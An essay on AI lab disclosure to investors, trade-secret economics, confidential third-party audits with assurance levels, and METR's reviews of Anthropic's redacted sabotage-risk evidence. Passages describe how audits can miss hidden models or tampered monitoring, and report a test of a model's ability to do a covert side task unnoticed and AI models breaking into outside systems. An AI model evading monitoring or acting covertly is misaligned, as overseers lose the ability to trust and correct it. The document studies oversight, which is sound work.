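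Verrecchia's model is often criticized for assuming that disclosure costs every company the same, whatever its news. Smith distinguishes two cases. If a company has made a technical advance that competitors can't copy, the news may lead them to cut back, so the company wants everyone to know. If the news is that demand for a common product is strong, competitors expand, so the company would rather keep quiet. A lab's test result can have both effects. A high score on a hacking test may impress customers and discourage weaker rivals but also spur on the strongest rival and alarm regulators, so it is hard to place on a single scale from bad to good.

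In these models, managers also care only about today's share price, so they never volunteer bad news. Smith points out that real managers often do, perhaps to build a reputation for openness or to avoid lawsuits. AI labs have also volunteered bad news, for example when they disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' systems.

### Do companies disclose less when secrets matter more?

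Researchers struggled for years to show that companies withhold information because they fear rivals rather than for other reasons. They usually couldn't observe the cost of disclosure, so they used the amount of competition in an industry as a proxy, although it is unclear in theory whether competition raises or lowers that cost. Motives were also hard to separate, since a manager who won't reveal how much each division earns may be hiding a profitable one from competitors or an unprofitable one from shareholders.

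Li, Lin and Zhang (2018), in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*, avoided both problems by studying how companies responded to a legal change. Since the 1970s, courts in some US states have adopted a doctrine called inevitable disclosure, which lets a company stop an employee from joining another firm on the ground that the employee would inevitably reveal its secrets there. When rivals can learn less by hiring staff, they have more reason to study a company's public filings, so each disclosure does the company more harm. The researchers could see how companies responded because courts adopted the doctrine at different times.

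The companies disclosed less about who their customers were. The researchers chose this item because a company certainly knows its customers, and their names matter more to competitors than to anyone else. The study covered more than 28,000 firm-years (one company's record for one year) between 1994 and 2010, according to Tan, writing for Singapore Management University. The legal change came from the courts, not the companies, so this is good evidence that it caused the drop in disclosure.

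The response was stronger in industries where new competitors threatened to enter, and at companies that depended less on outside finance. AI labs face many new competitors but also need huge amounts of outside money, so the first finding suggests a stronger response from them and the second a weaker one. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in California, whose courts reject the doctrine, so their researchers can move to a rival fairly freely. By the study's reasoning, a written disclosure harms these labs less than it would elsewhere, because rivals can already learn some of its contents by hiring.

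*The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency* (Glaeser, 2018) examines how trade secrecy affects what companies disclose. Glaeser measured companies' reliance on trade secrets using their annual reports and later lawsuits. He also used the dates on which states passed the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law, which provides some evidence that the effects are causal. Companies that came to rely more on secrecy disclosed less proprietary information and volunteered more information of other kinds. In the dissertation version, he concludes that they became less transparent overall.

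Two other studies of the inevitable-disclosure rulings fit this pattern. *The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward-looking financial information* reports that managers forecast earnings more often, and further ahead, after the courts in their state recognised the doctrine. Callen, Fang and Zhang found in *Protection of proprietary information and financial reporting opacity* that companies' financial reports became more opaque. A lab might publish long policy documents while giving less detail on test results, so page count is a poor measure of its openness to investors.

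### What redaction does to the share price

Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, studied companies that removed proprietary details from the contracts they filed with the SEC. Dealers buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, partly to protect themselves against traders who know more than they do. When companies redacted, the part of the gap that covers this risk widened. Large trades also moved the price more, and the shares changed hands less often. These results suggest that investors feared trading against someone better informed.

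The result is an association, so redaction may not be the cause. A company may redact a contract because it has entered an uncertain new business, which would have made traders nervous anyway. Companies were more likely to redact if they were losing money or faced strong competition. They were less likely to redact if they were issuing long-term debt, which suggests that companies are more open when they need lenders.

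Redaction seems to be expensive when a company first sells shares to the public. Boone (2016), in *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering*, describes her study with Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson of 2,199 companies that listed between 1996 and 2011. About 40% had redacted at least one important contract. The average company's shares rose about 21% on the first day, so it had sold them for less than the market would pay. The rise was about seven percentage points larger at companies that redacted than at similar companies that did not. On an offering as large as SpaceX's, which raised about $75 billion, seven points would come to about $5 billion. But the typical company in the study was far smaller, so the effect may not hold for an offering that large.

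The redacting companies also took 13 days longer to list, and their share prices swung more for about three years. Their owners seem to have expected a discount. Insiders sold their shares more slowly, and the companies raised proportionately more money in later offerings, once investors had seen some results. Boone and her co-authors controlled for other influences on the first-day rise. But companies that redact tend to be younger and spend more on research, and investors may find them hard to value for reasons that statistical controls don't capture.

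The JOBS Act of 2012 let smaller companies disclose less when they went public. Research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business produced a similar estimate, finding that investors underpriced these companies' shares by an average of 7%, which cost each company about $10 million. This is somewhat stronger evidence than a comparison of companies that chose to redact, but the most important information the companies left out was about executive pay, which has little in common with a safety test.

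### After the SEC eased its rules

Companies may redact a contract term from an SEC filing only if the term is immaterial. Until the rules changed, they could do so only if disclosing it would also cause competitive harm. In *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022) call these two conditions inherently contradictory, because a detail that could help a rival will often interest an investor too. They found that share prices took longer to reflect new information after redacted contracts were filed than after unredacted ones, and that insiders traded more. This suggests that some of the details companies redacted as immaterial mattered to investors.

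Thompson and colleagues found that once companies could redact without first asking the SEC, from April 2019, they redacted more often and the insider trading became more pronounced. The speed at which prices absorbed information did not change. The new rule applied to all listed companies at once, so its effects are harder to separate from everything else that changed around 2019 than the effects of court rulings that came state by state.

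Secrecy can increase insider trading, a cost that the simple model leaves out. If a lab's executives know that a failed test will delay a product and the shareholders don't, the executives can sell their shares before the news comes out. This would usually be illegal, but shareholders who don't know about the test will struggle to recognize the sale as insider trading.

Bao, Kim and Su (2022), in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, tried to separate honest redactions from dishonest ones by looking at short sellers, who profit when a share price falls and often detect trouble early. The researchers treated short selling that ordinary reasons couldn't explain as a sign that managers were withholding bad news. Companies with more of this unexplained short selling asked the SEC for more redactions in the following quarter, even after the researchers accounted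 for competition.

When short sellers had been active, redactions tended to precede poor profits and share returns, and a greater risk that the share price would crash. Otherwise, they tended to precede good performance, as one would expect if the company was protecting something valuable. This matches Verrecchia's model, in which both good and bad companies stay silent. The results don't prove causation, because the bad news wasn't assigned at random and short selling is an imperfect sign of what managers know.

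Managers hid more when they held more of their wealth in company shares, when lawsuits were less likely and when large institutions watched the company less closely. An investor might therefore give more weight to silence at a lab whose shareholders have little power.

### Would an AI lab pay the same price?

The leading labs have often had more investors wanting shares than shares to sell. A lab in that position can be secretive, lose the investors who object and still raise all the money it wants at its intended price. No study of share prices would detect the loss of those investors, but the effect could become visible later if the lab needed money when investors were more cautious.

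In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) value an investment at its expected return minus λσ, where σ measures how uncertain the return is and λ measures how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. They think λ is low when excitement about AI is high, which helps explain why enthusiastic investors ask for so little information.

Suppose an investment has an expected return of 30% and a σ of 40 points, and a good safety report would reduce σ to 30 points. The report would raise the investment's value from 10 to 15 for an investor with a λ of 0.5, but only from 26 to 27 for one with a λ of 0.1. The second investor has little reason to argue with the lab over a report. This assumes that the report wouldn't change the expected return. If it revealed that a major product might never launch, both investors would want to read it.

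A private lab also lacks some of the critics that a listed company has, because it is difficult to bet against private shares. Investors who think a lab is hiding something mostly stay away, which leaves the optimists to set the price. Secrecy could therefore raise the price for a while if it makes investors disagree more about what the lab is worth.

The studies mostly concern customer names and contract terms. Investors can usually see that a company has blacked out a passage in a contract and can offer a lower price, but nobody outside a lab can see which incidents are missing from its public reports. Investors may therefore underestimate how much the lab is withholding and pay too much. In Verrecchia's model, they do not make this mistake on average.

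A more basic problem, which Tomei and colleagues point out, is that an investor's expected return leaves out harm to outsiders unless the investor deliberately includes it. Shareholders also cannot lose more than they invested. If an accident would bankrupt a lab, its shareholders lose the same amount whether the accident does $2 trillion of damage or $20 trillion. A dangerous lab can therefore be worth a lot to its owners, and even perfectly informed investors might pay a high price for it. The studies are evidence about how secrecy affects share prices, but a lab's share price may be a poor guide to how dangerous its models are.

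### When disclosure costs investors more than ignorance

Labs can reasonably reply that an investor owns part of the lab, so if a disclosure helps a rival, the investor bears part of the loss. Verrecchia's model supports this reply. In the model, investors already pay the right price on average for companies that stay silent, so forcing those companies to disclose would not raise their average price. If disclosure costs 0.2, the requirement would take 0.2 from each of them. Smith notes that a company in this model would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose anything.

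Boone's study also offers the labs some support. In the three years after listing, the companies that redacted were more profitable than others in their industry, and their sales grew faster. A company might sensibly accept a seven-point discount on the shares it sells if the secret it protects is worth more to the whole business than the discount costs. But the redacting companies may have done well because they had better products to begin with, so their success doesn't show how much secrecy contributed.

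An investor's loss also depends on what else the investor owns. Dozens of funds have stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if a secret passes from one lab to the other, such a fund recovers part of its loss. The public may also gain when a safety method spreads, although it could lose if the secret speeds up a race to build more dangerous models. *Proprietary Knowledge Protection and Product Market Performance* raises the concern that limits on the spread of knowledge can strengthen established firms and make it harder for new ones to compete, which shareholders of an established lab might welcome.

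The strength of the labs' reply depends on c, the cost of disclosure, which is high for a new training method but close to zero for the names of outside evaluators or the date of the last security review. In the model, only the worst companies stay silent when c is that low, so an investor has good reason to be suspicious of a lab that refuses to disclose even this information.

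## How would a confidential third-party attestation work?

In a confidential third-party attestation, a competent outside examiner reviews the evidence for a claim the lab has made and signs a conclusion on whether it is true. Investors see the conclusion but not the evidence. Disclosure does the lab less competitive harm because rivals also learn only the conclusion, and investors have better grounds for believing the claim than the lab's own word.

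Brundage and colleagues describe in detail how this could work at AI labs. Under their proposal, auditors would check a lab's claims and judge its practices against its own safety policies, the law and industry standards. The audit would cover the whole company rather than one model. A lab could start smaller by asking an auditor to attest to a single claim.

### From a claim to a signed report

The lab begins by making a claim that an outsider could find to be false, such as "Before every public release this year, we completed the tests in our safety policy." An auditor can check this by comparing the policy, the release dates and the test logs. A claim like "Our testing is rigorous" is too vague to check.

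A badly chosen claim can make a careful audit useless. The claim about public releases doesn't cover models that only the lab's staff use, or the security of the servers that hold the model weights. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion that is true of the part the auditor examined but not of the company as a whole. They want auditors to be free to widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected. An investor with enough bargaining power could also propose the claim rather than let the lab choose it.

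The lab and the auditor then agree on criteria, such as whether a test that finished a day after the release counts as a failure. Brundage and colleagues favour writing the criteria down before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can tailor them to the findings. They acknowledge that AI auditing does not yet have detailed, generally accepted criteria. Two competent auditors might therefore reach different conclusions from the same records.

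The contract also settles what the auditor may see. If the lab refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the refusal should count against it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a prototype method for such audits. It uses a four-step scale, and the lowest grade means the auditor had too little access to judge. If any stage of a system's development gets that grade, so does the whole system. Investors should welcome a rule like this, because a lab could otherwise withhold its worst file and earn a good grade on the rest.

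Next, the auditor examines the evidence under an NDA, often in the lab's offices or on a monitored laptop that the lab supplies. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", whose members read the other side's confidential documents but stay out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A lab can also divide its secrets among several auditors so that none sees them all. Software may eventually help. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a system that runs an evaluation in a sealed-off part of a chip, which protects both the lab's model and the evaluator's questions. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials had covered only small models outside commercial use.

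Secrets could also leak from an auditor, but a team of a dozen people adds far less risk than a few hundred investors would. However, an auditor that works for several labs would be an attractive target for spies.

Tight security can make an audit worse. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, lets a lab restrict its auditor's note-taking and forbid the auditor to copy or remove documents. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work so well that another auditor with the full report and the same access could repeat the key steps. An auditor who leaves the building without notes can't do that. The auditor could solve this by writing full notes and leaving them in a locked room at the lab.

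The lab then reads a draft. It can correct factual errors and supply missing context, and the auditor records any remaining objections. The lab can also request redactions. The auditor needs to handle these separately from corrections, because a redaction changes who can read a finding but not the finding itself. A lab embarrassed by a finding has a motive to call it a trade secret. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for disputes over redactions.

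The auditor issues a full report and a summary for readers who may not see the full report. If the lab writes the summary, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor should sign a statement that it is fair. Without that signature, investors would again be relying on the lab's account.

The conclusion lapses when the conditions behind it change. It might hold only for one version of a model with a particular set of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters, such as how the lab makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor continuously for smaller changes. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should cancel a conclusion. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than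 the methods for evaluating them. Investors would also need somewhere to check whether a summary is still valid, since their saved copy wouldn't show that it had lapsed.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale of how much confidence an audit of a lab can give. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

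| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor sees | Deception it could miss | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through remote access, with safeguards on and off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
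| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; past incidents; staff from several departments | Hidden models or training runs, long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud | Expected by mid-2026, given investment in protecting secrets |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Tampering with the monitoring system, or collusion among several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
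| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records from all the computing hardware; facilities and staff at short notice | Evasion methods that are new even to expert designers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Suppose a lab trains a model that fails a cyberattack test, then omits the model from the list it gives the auditor. At AAL-1, the auditor would almost certainly not discover the omission. The auditor tests the listed models, and may well find dangerous abilities in them, but largely accepts the lab's statements about everything else.

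An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the lab's own tests, reads the records of release decisions, and confirms that the model being examined is the one on sale. This can expose a lab that reports only its best scores or ignores its own release rules. The auditor still assumes that the sampled records are typical and that the lab isn't actively lying, and so would probably miss the hidden model.

At AAL-3, the auditor tracks how the lab uses its computing power, so a large unreported training run would leave a gap in the accounts unless the lab also falsified the monitoring. AAL-4 starts from the assumption that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. It borrows from arms-control verification and includes surprise inspections, separate audit teams and rewards for employees who report hidden computing power.

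Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote. Their dates assumed that large investments would begin soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier AI developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

For now, investors can expect audits that are better at catching mistakes than fraud, so an audit would give limited comfort to an investor who fears another Theranos. But a lab that wanted to deceive an AAL-1 auditor would usually have to put false statements in writing, which would help investors prove intent in a later lawsuit. The price shouldn't be much of an obstacle for labs that raise billions of dollars. Staff time and the lab's fear of exposing its secrets probably matter more.

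### Which report would an investor get?

Under the proposal, the full report would go only to the lab's board, its senior executives and sometimes regulators. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and outsiders could get a standard summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues count investors, users and insurers as outsiders, so even a large shareholder would get the same summary as a journalist.

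A fund with a representative on the board has a better chance of seeing the full report. Delaware courts have generally allowed an investor to see what its director sees, if everyone understood that the director represented the investor. A lab that wants only directors to see the full report should therefore get a written agreement to that effect.

A private lab could also show the lightly redacted version to its lead investor under an NDA. The proposal doesn't rule this out, and companies already give potential buyers similar access. Publishing the summary is simpler for a listed lab, because a private briefing on a material finding would stop the recipient from trading.

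### How SOC reports serve two groups of readers

Technology companies have faced a similar problem for years. A cloud company's customers want to know that their data is safe, but the company can't let every customer inspect its defences. Instead, it hires an accounting firm to examine them and write a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

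A SOC 2 report describes a company's system and the controls (rules and safeguards) that protect it, and gives an accountant's opinion of them. Because the details could help an attacker, the report is restricted to certain readers, and companies normally ask for an NDA before sharing it. A SOC 3 report applies the same criteria but leaves out the detailed controls and test results. Anyone may read it, and companies often post it on their websites.

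SOC 2 reports come in two types. Suppose a lab requires two people to approve every transfer of model weights. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether that rule, as it stood on June 30, was suitable for its purpose. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also samples transfers from, say, January to June and checks whether two people approved each one. A lab could introduce the rule on June 29 and get a good Type 1 report, so investors should prefer Type 2.

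| Report | What the opinion covers | Who may use it | Test results included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Design of the controls at one date | Named groups of readers | No |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Design, and operation over a period | Named groups of readers | Yes |
| SOC 3 | Normally design and operation over a period | Anyone | No |

METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* is a Type 1 report on the platform that the nonprofit uses to test AI models. The accounting firm Insight Assurance concluded that the security controls were suitably designed as of August 1, 2025. It signed the report on December 16, more than four months later. The firm did not examine Amazon's cloud service, which hosts the platform, and assumed that Amazon's controls worked. It also warned that controls may become inadequate as conditions change.

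The report restricts its use to METR's management, current and prospective users and business partners, their advisers, and regulators with enough knowledge to understand it. But METR hosts a copy on its website, so the restriction does little to keep the contents secret. It mainly establishes whom the accountants were writing for, which matters if a reader later sues them.

A lab could copy this arrangement for safety information, with a detailed report for investors who sign an NDA and a short one for everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer SOC 2 reports to business customers, and investors can ask for them too. But these reports cover controls on data and access, for which accountants have long-established criteria. They don't cover whether a model gives useful help with a cyberattack.

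### Audits since January 2026

The labs have made some progress at the lowest level. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, and METR has carried out further assessments since. No lab is widely known to have completed an AAL-2 audit. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* introduced an organisation that promotes such audits. It plans some pilots but doesn't intend to become a regular auditor.

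Illinois became the first US state to require audits of AI developers when its governor signed the Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published.

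Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a redacted version and a summary. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The attorney general may therefore have trouble telling whether a lab has redacted too much.

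The audit will also cover less than most investors would ask about. It covers compliance with the part of the Act that requires labs to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that deletes one customer's files would be far below that threshold. A lab could also write a modest plan, follow it exactly and get a clean report.

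However, the same part of the Illinois Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Read literally, the Act therefore requires auditors to look for such statements too. These checks would be valuable to anyone who relied on the statements when investing. The auditor does not have to approve the lab's summary, but the ban on misleading statements should discourage a lab from distorting it.

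*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for companies of this size. It suggests that labs consider a trial audit before the duty begins. An investor negotiating with a lab in 2027 could ask to see the trial audit's summary.

Other governments are still preparing the ground:

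- California enacted two laws in September 2026, which StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes as a framework for independent verifiers and a state registry of auditors. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, one asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards, and the other bars unregistered firms from auditing AI.
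- Virginia has ordered a study of whether and how to license auditors.
- In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits of the largest AI companies. OpenAI supports parts of it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and had not previously backed a federal audit requirement.

Suitable auditors may be hard to find. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a newspaper column, argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. Accountants know how to test records and controls, but seldom how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons. Few specialists can do that, and they often hold shares in the labs. Brundage and colleagues would let large firms hire specialists as subcontractors, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. *Trust but Verify*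 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that California needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators.

### A specimen summary

The summary below shows what an investor might receive. The lab, the auditor and all the figures are invented.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | From April 1 to September 30, 2026, the lab completed the cyberattack tests in its safety policy before every public release, and released no model above the policy's danger threshold. |
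| Scope | Four public releases, at AAL-2. The auditor did not examine internal models, versions built for single customers or the security of model weights. |
| Evidence seen | Logs of all 60 tests; approval records for the four releases; interviews with nine employees; the full incident log of 240 entries. The auditor reran 12 tests and regraded 30 incidents, both chosen at random. The lab refused no request. |
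| Conclusion | The claim is accurate, apart from the exception below. |
| Exceptions | For one release, the lab finished two of the 15 tests six days late. Neither result crossed the threshold. |
| Unresolved incidents | Critical: none. Serious: two, the older one open for 74 days. Minor: 11. The auditor agreed with the lab's grade for all 30 sampled incidents. |
| Redactions | Four passages in the full report, two on test methods and two on unfixed flaws. None affects the conclusion. |
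| Valid until | March 31, 2027, or earlier if the lab changes its safeguards, releases a model above the threshold or has a critical incident. |

An investor can infer that the lab has a release rule and mostly follows it, but broke it at least once, which suggests that launch dates sometimes take priority over tests. An accountant would call this attestation a qualified opinion, one that is favourable except on a stated point. The investor also learns that two serious problems remain open, and can ask the lab when it expects to fix them.

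The samples are good evidence against widespread carelessness. If the lab had misgraded 21 of its 240 incidents, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them only about 5% of the time. The samples are much weaker evidence against a single lie. If the lab had falsified one of the 60 test results, the 12 reruns would have had an 80% chance of missing it. Sampling the log also can't reveal an incident that nobody entered.

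The investor cannot conclude that the models are safe, because the auditor confirmed only that they stayed below a threshold the lab chose, on tests the lab wrote. Another lab with a stricter policy might have safer models but a worse summary. The scope also leaves out internal models, which may be the lab's most capable.

The summary expires on March 31, 2027. Its finding about April to September will still be true after that, but the auditor will no longer support using it as a guide to how the lab behaves. If the summary lapses early, investors will know that one of the three listed events has happened, even if the lab gives no explanation. A publicly traded lab would have to consider whether the event itself is material and needs an announcement.

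### Can an investor sue over a wrong summary?

Suppose the lab skipped half the tests and the auditor never opened the test logs. The lab can sue the auditor for breach of contract, but it is unlikely to complain that the auditor missed the skipped tests. The investor who lost money usually has no contract with the auditor.

The leading American case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). The accounting firm Touche, Niven certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Company, and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. Ultramares, a finance company, saw one and lent Stern money. Stern, which had falsified its books and was insolvent, soon collapsed.

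New York's highest court held that Ultramares could not sue the accountants for ordinary negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that one careless mistake would otherwise expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court allowed a new trial on the fraud claim, because accountants who certify something without genuinely believing it may be committing fraud even if they didn't know it was false.

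New York later relaxed the rule slightly. Since *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), an outsider can sue accountants for negligence if they knew that this outsider would rely on their work for a particular purpose, and did something that showed they understood this. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), which concerned people who had invested in Osborne Computer shortly before it failed, California's supreme court held that only the client can sue an auditor for ordinary negligence. But others can sue over a careless misstatement if the auditor meant to influence them, or a limited group to which they belong, in a particular kind of transaction.

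Who the summary is addressed to therefore matters a good deal. If the auditor prepared it for twelve named funds that were deciding whether to join a funding round, those funds would have a reasonable argument for a negligence claim in either state. Someone who found the same summary on the lab's website would have very little chance of winning one.

Auditors often ask outside readers to sign a non-reliance letter before reading a report. The reader accepts that the auditor owes them no duty, and promises not to sue the auditor or share the report. Courts differ on how far such a letter protects an auditor who lied. In a reliance letter, the auditor instead agrees that a named reader may rely on the report, usually with a cap on damages. A fund that signs a non-reliance letter may still learn something useful from the report, but it should not count on recovering money from the auditor.

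Securities law gives investors some further protection. An investor can sue an auditor under Rule 10b-5 for making a false statement deliberately or recklessly. If a listed lab includes the auditor's report in its prospectus and the auditor consents to being named as an expert, buyers can sue the auditor under section 11 without proving intent. The auditor can defend itself by showing that it investigated with reasonable care. Many auditors would probably refuse consent. The Illinois Act doesn't help investors directly, since only the attorney general can enforce it.

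Brundage and colleagues point out that AI auditors have far less money than the labs they examine, and that auditors liable to everyone might turn down the riskiest systems, where an audit would be most useful. They favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice in good faith, as long as it doesn't leave both the auditor and the lab free of responsibility for the same harm.

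The investor's best claim is usually against the lab, because a small specialist auditor could not repay a large fund's losses. In a private funding round, the lab's contractual guarantee of its statements can also cover the summary and everything the lab told the auditor. The fund could then sue the lab over a false statement, even if the fund had signed a non-reliance letter with the auditor.

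## What happened when outside evaluators were shown a lab's confidential evidence?

METR has produced the closest real examples of such an attestation. It has examined Anthropic's confidential evidence at least five times since 2025 and published its conclusions. In the early reviews, Anthropic withheld little from the public, and METR mostly agreed with those decisions. In November 2026, two weeks before its shares began trading, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

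According to its home page, METR's purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems. It was not working for investors. It mainly asks whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and has little reason to count how often one damages a client's files. But it had to agree with Anthropic on what it could see and publish, and an auditor reporting to investors would have to do the same.

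### Small redactions that METR could check

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own could help cause a catastrophe, for instance by tampering with safety research. To write its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the report with and without redactions, along with a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams. It questioned key staff and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. It also had Anthropic complete a checklist confirming the assumptions behind METR's judgement, but it could not publish the answers.

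Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions using four criteria. Scope is the kind and amount of information the lab removed. Justification is whether METR agrees with the lab's stated reasons. Balance is whether the redactions fairly weigh the lab's legitimate interests against the public's interest in knowing. Materiality is whether any missing passage bears on METR's disagreements with the lab, which is narrower than the meaning in securities law, where materiality depends on what matters to an investor.

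METR found that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could trust that the unmarked passages were complete. But METR identified one important gap, which was that readers could not see why Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between two of its models. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added that it had shown METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, though it did not give readers the number. Effective compute is a measure of training that also accounts for better algorithms.

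METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version listed nine minor and three significant issues, partly because Anthropic had changed its report or supplied more information.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) applied the same tests to five passages that Anthropic had removed from its report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property. METR said that one of those four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had removed the fifth passage for public safety, and METR thought the stated reason should also have mentioned the company's own security. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. These corrections are small, but only someone who had read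 the removed text could make them. They would be valuable to an investor who suspects a lab of labeling embarrassing information as trade secrets.

Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and some of the answers led METR to soften or drop a criticism. A less flattering answer concerned a test of how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task during normal work without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the test had methodological problems and that the model had probably scored lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in other tests. METR included the admission in its published review, although Anthropic had disclosed the flaw only in private.

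### Evidence that never reached the report

The four tests apply only to passages that a lab writes and then removes. In May 2026 METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether AI could automate research and development. The section relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, but Anthropic had only summarised the results. METR (2026) explained in an updated version of the review that it had no specific redactions to assess. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the full results. A lab could therefore get a favourable review of its redactions by leaving awkward facts out of the first draft.

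The May review also shows that an evaluator can accept a lab's conclusion but find its evidence inadequate. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed, but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish this. The staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion, as did the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field. A summary saying only that METR agreed the risk was very low would be accurate, but it would not tell an investor that Anthropic's argument had failed. An attestation for investors should therefore state whether the auditor accepts the lab's evidence as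 well as whether it accepts the claim.

The same month, METR published *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between February 16 and March 16. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Readers who cannot see the evidence most need to know whether the redactions hide anything important, and METR answered that without revealing the companies' secrets. An investor could reasonably ask for a similar statement in any auditor summary.

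### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, which METR did mostly to analyse data.

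*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling its access "unprecedented". METR's staff saw measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could question Anthropic's interpretation of its scores but could not rerun the tests on those models. An investigation like this could probably still miss deliberate deception, as audits at the lower AI Assurance Levels could.

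Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

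When METR included other companies' models, the estimate dropped to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to such tests than its rivals do.

Mowshowitz notes that adding the confidential scores of newer internal models raised Anthropic's own estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He thinks a reader who saw only the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

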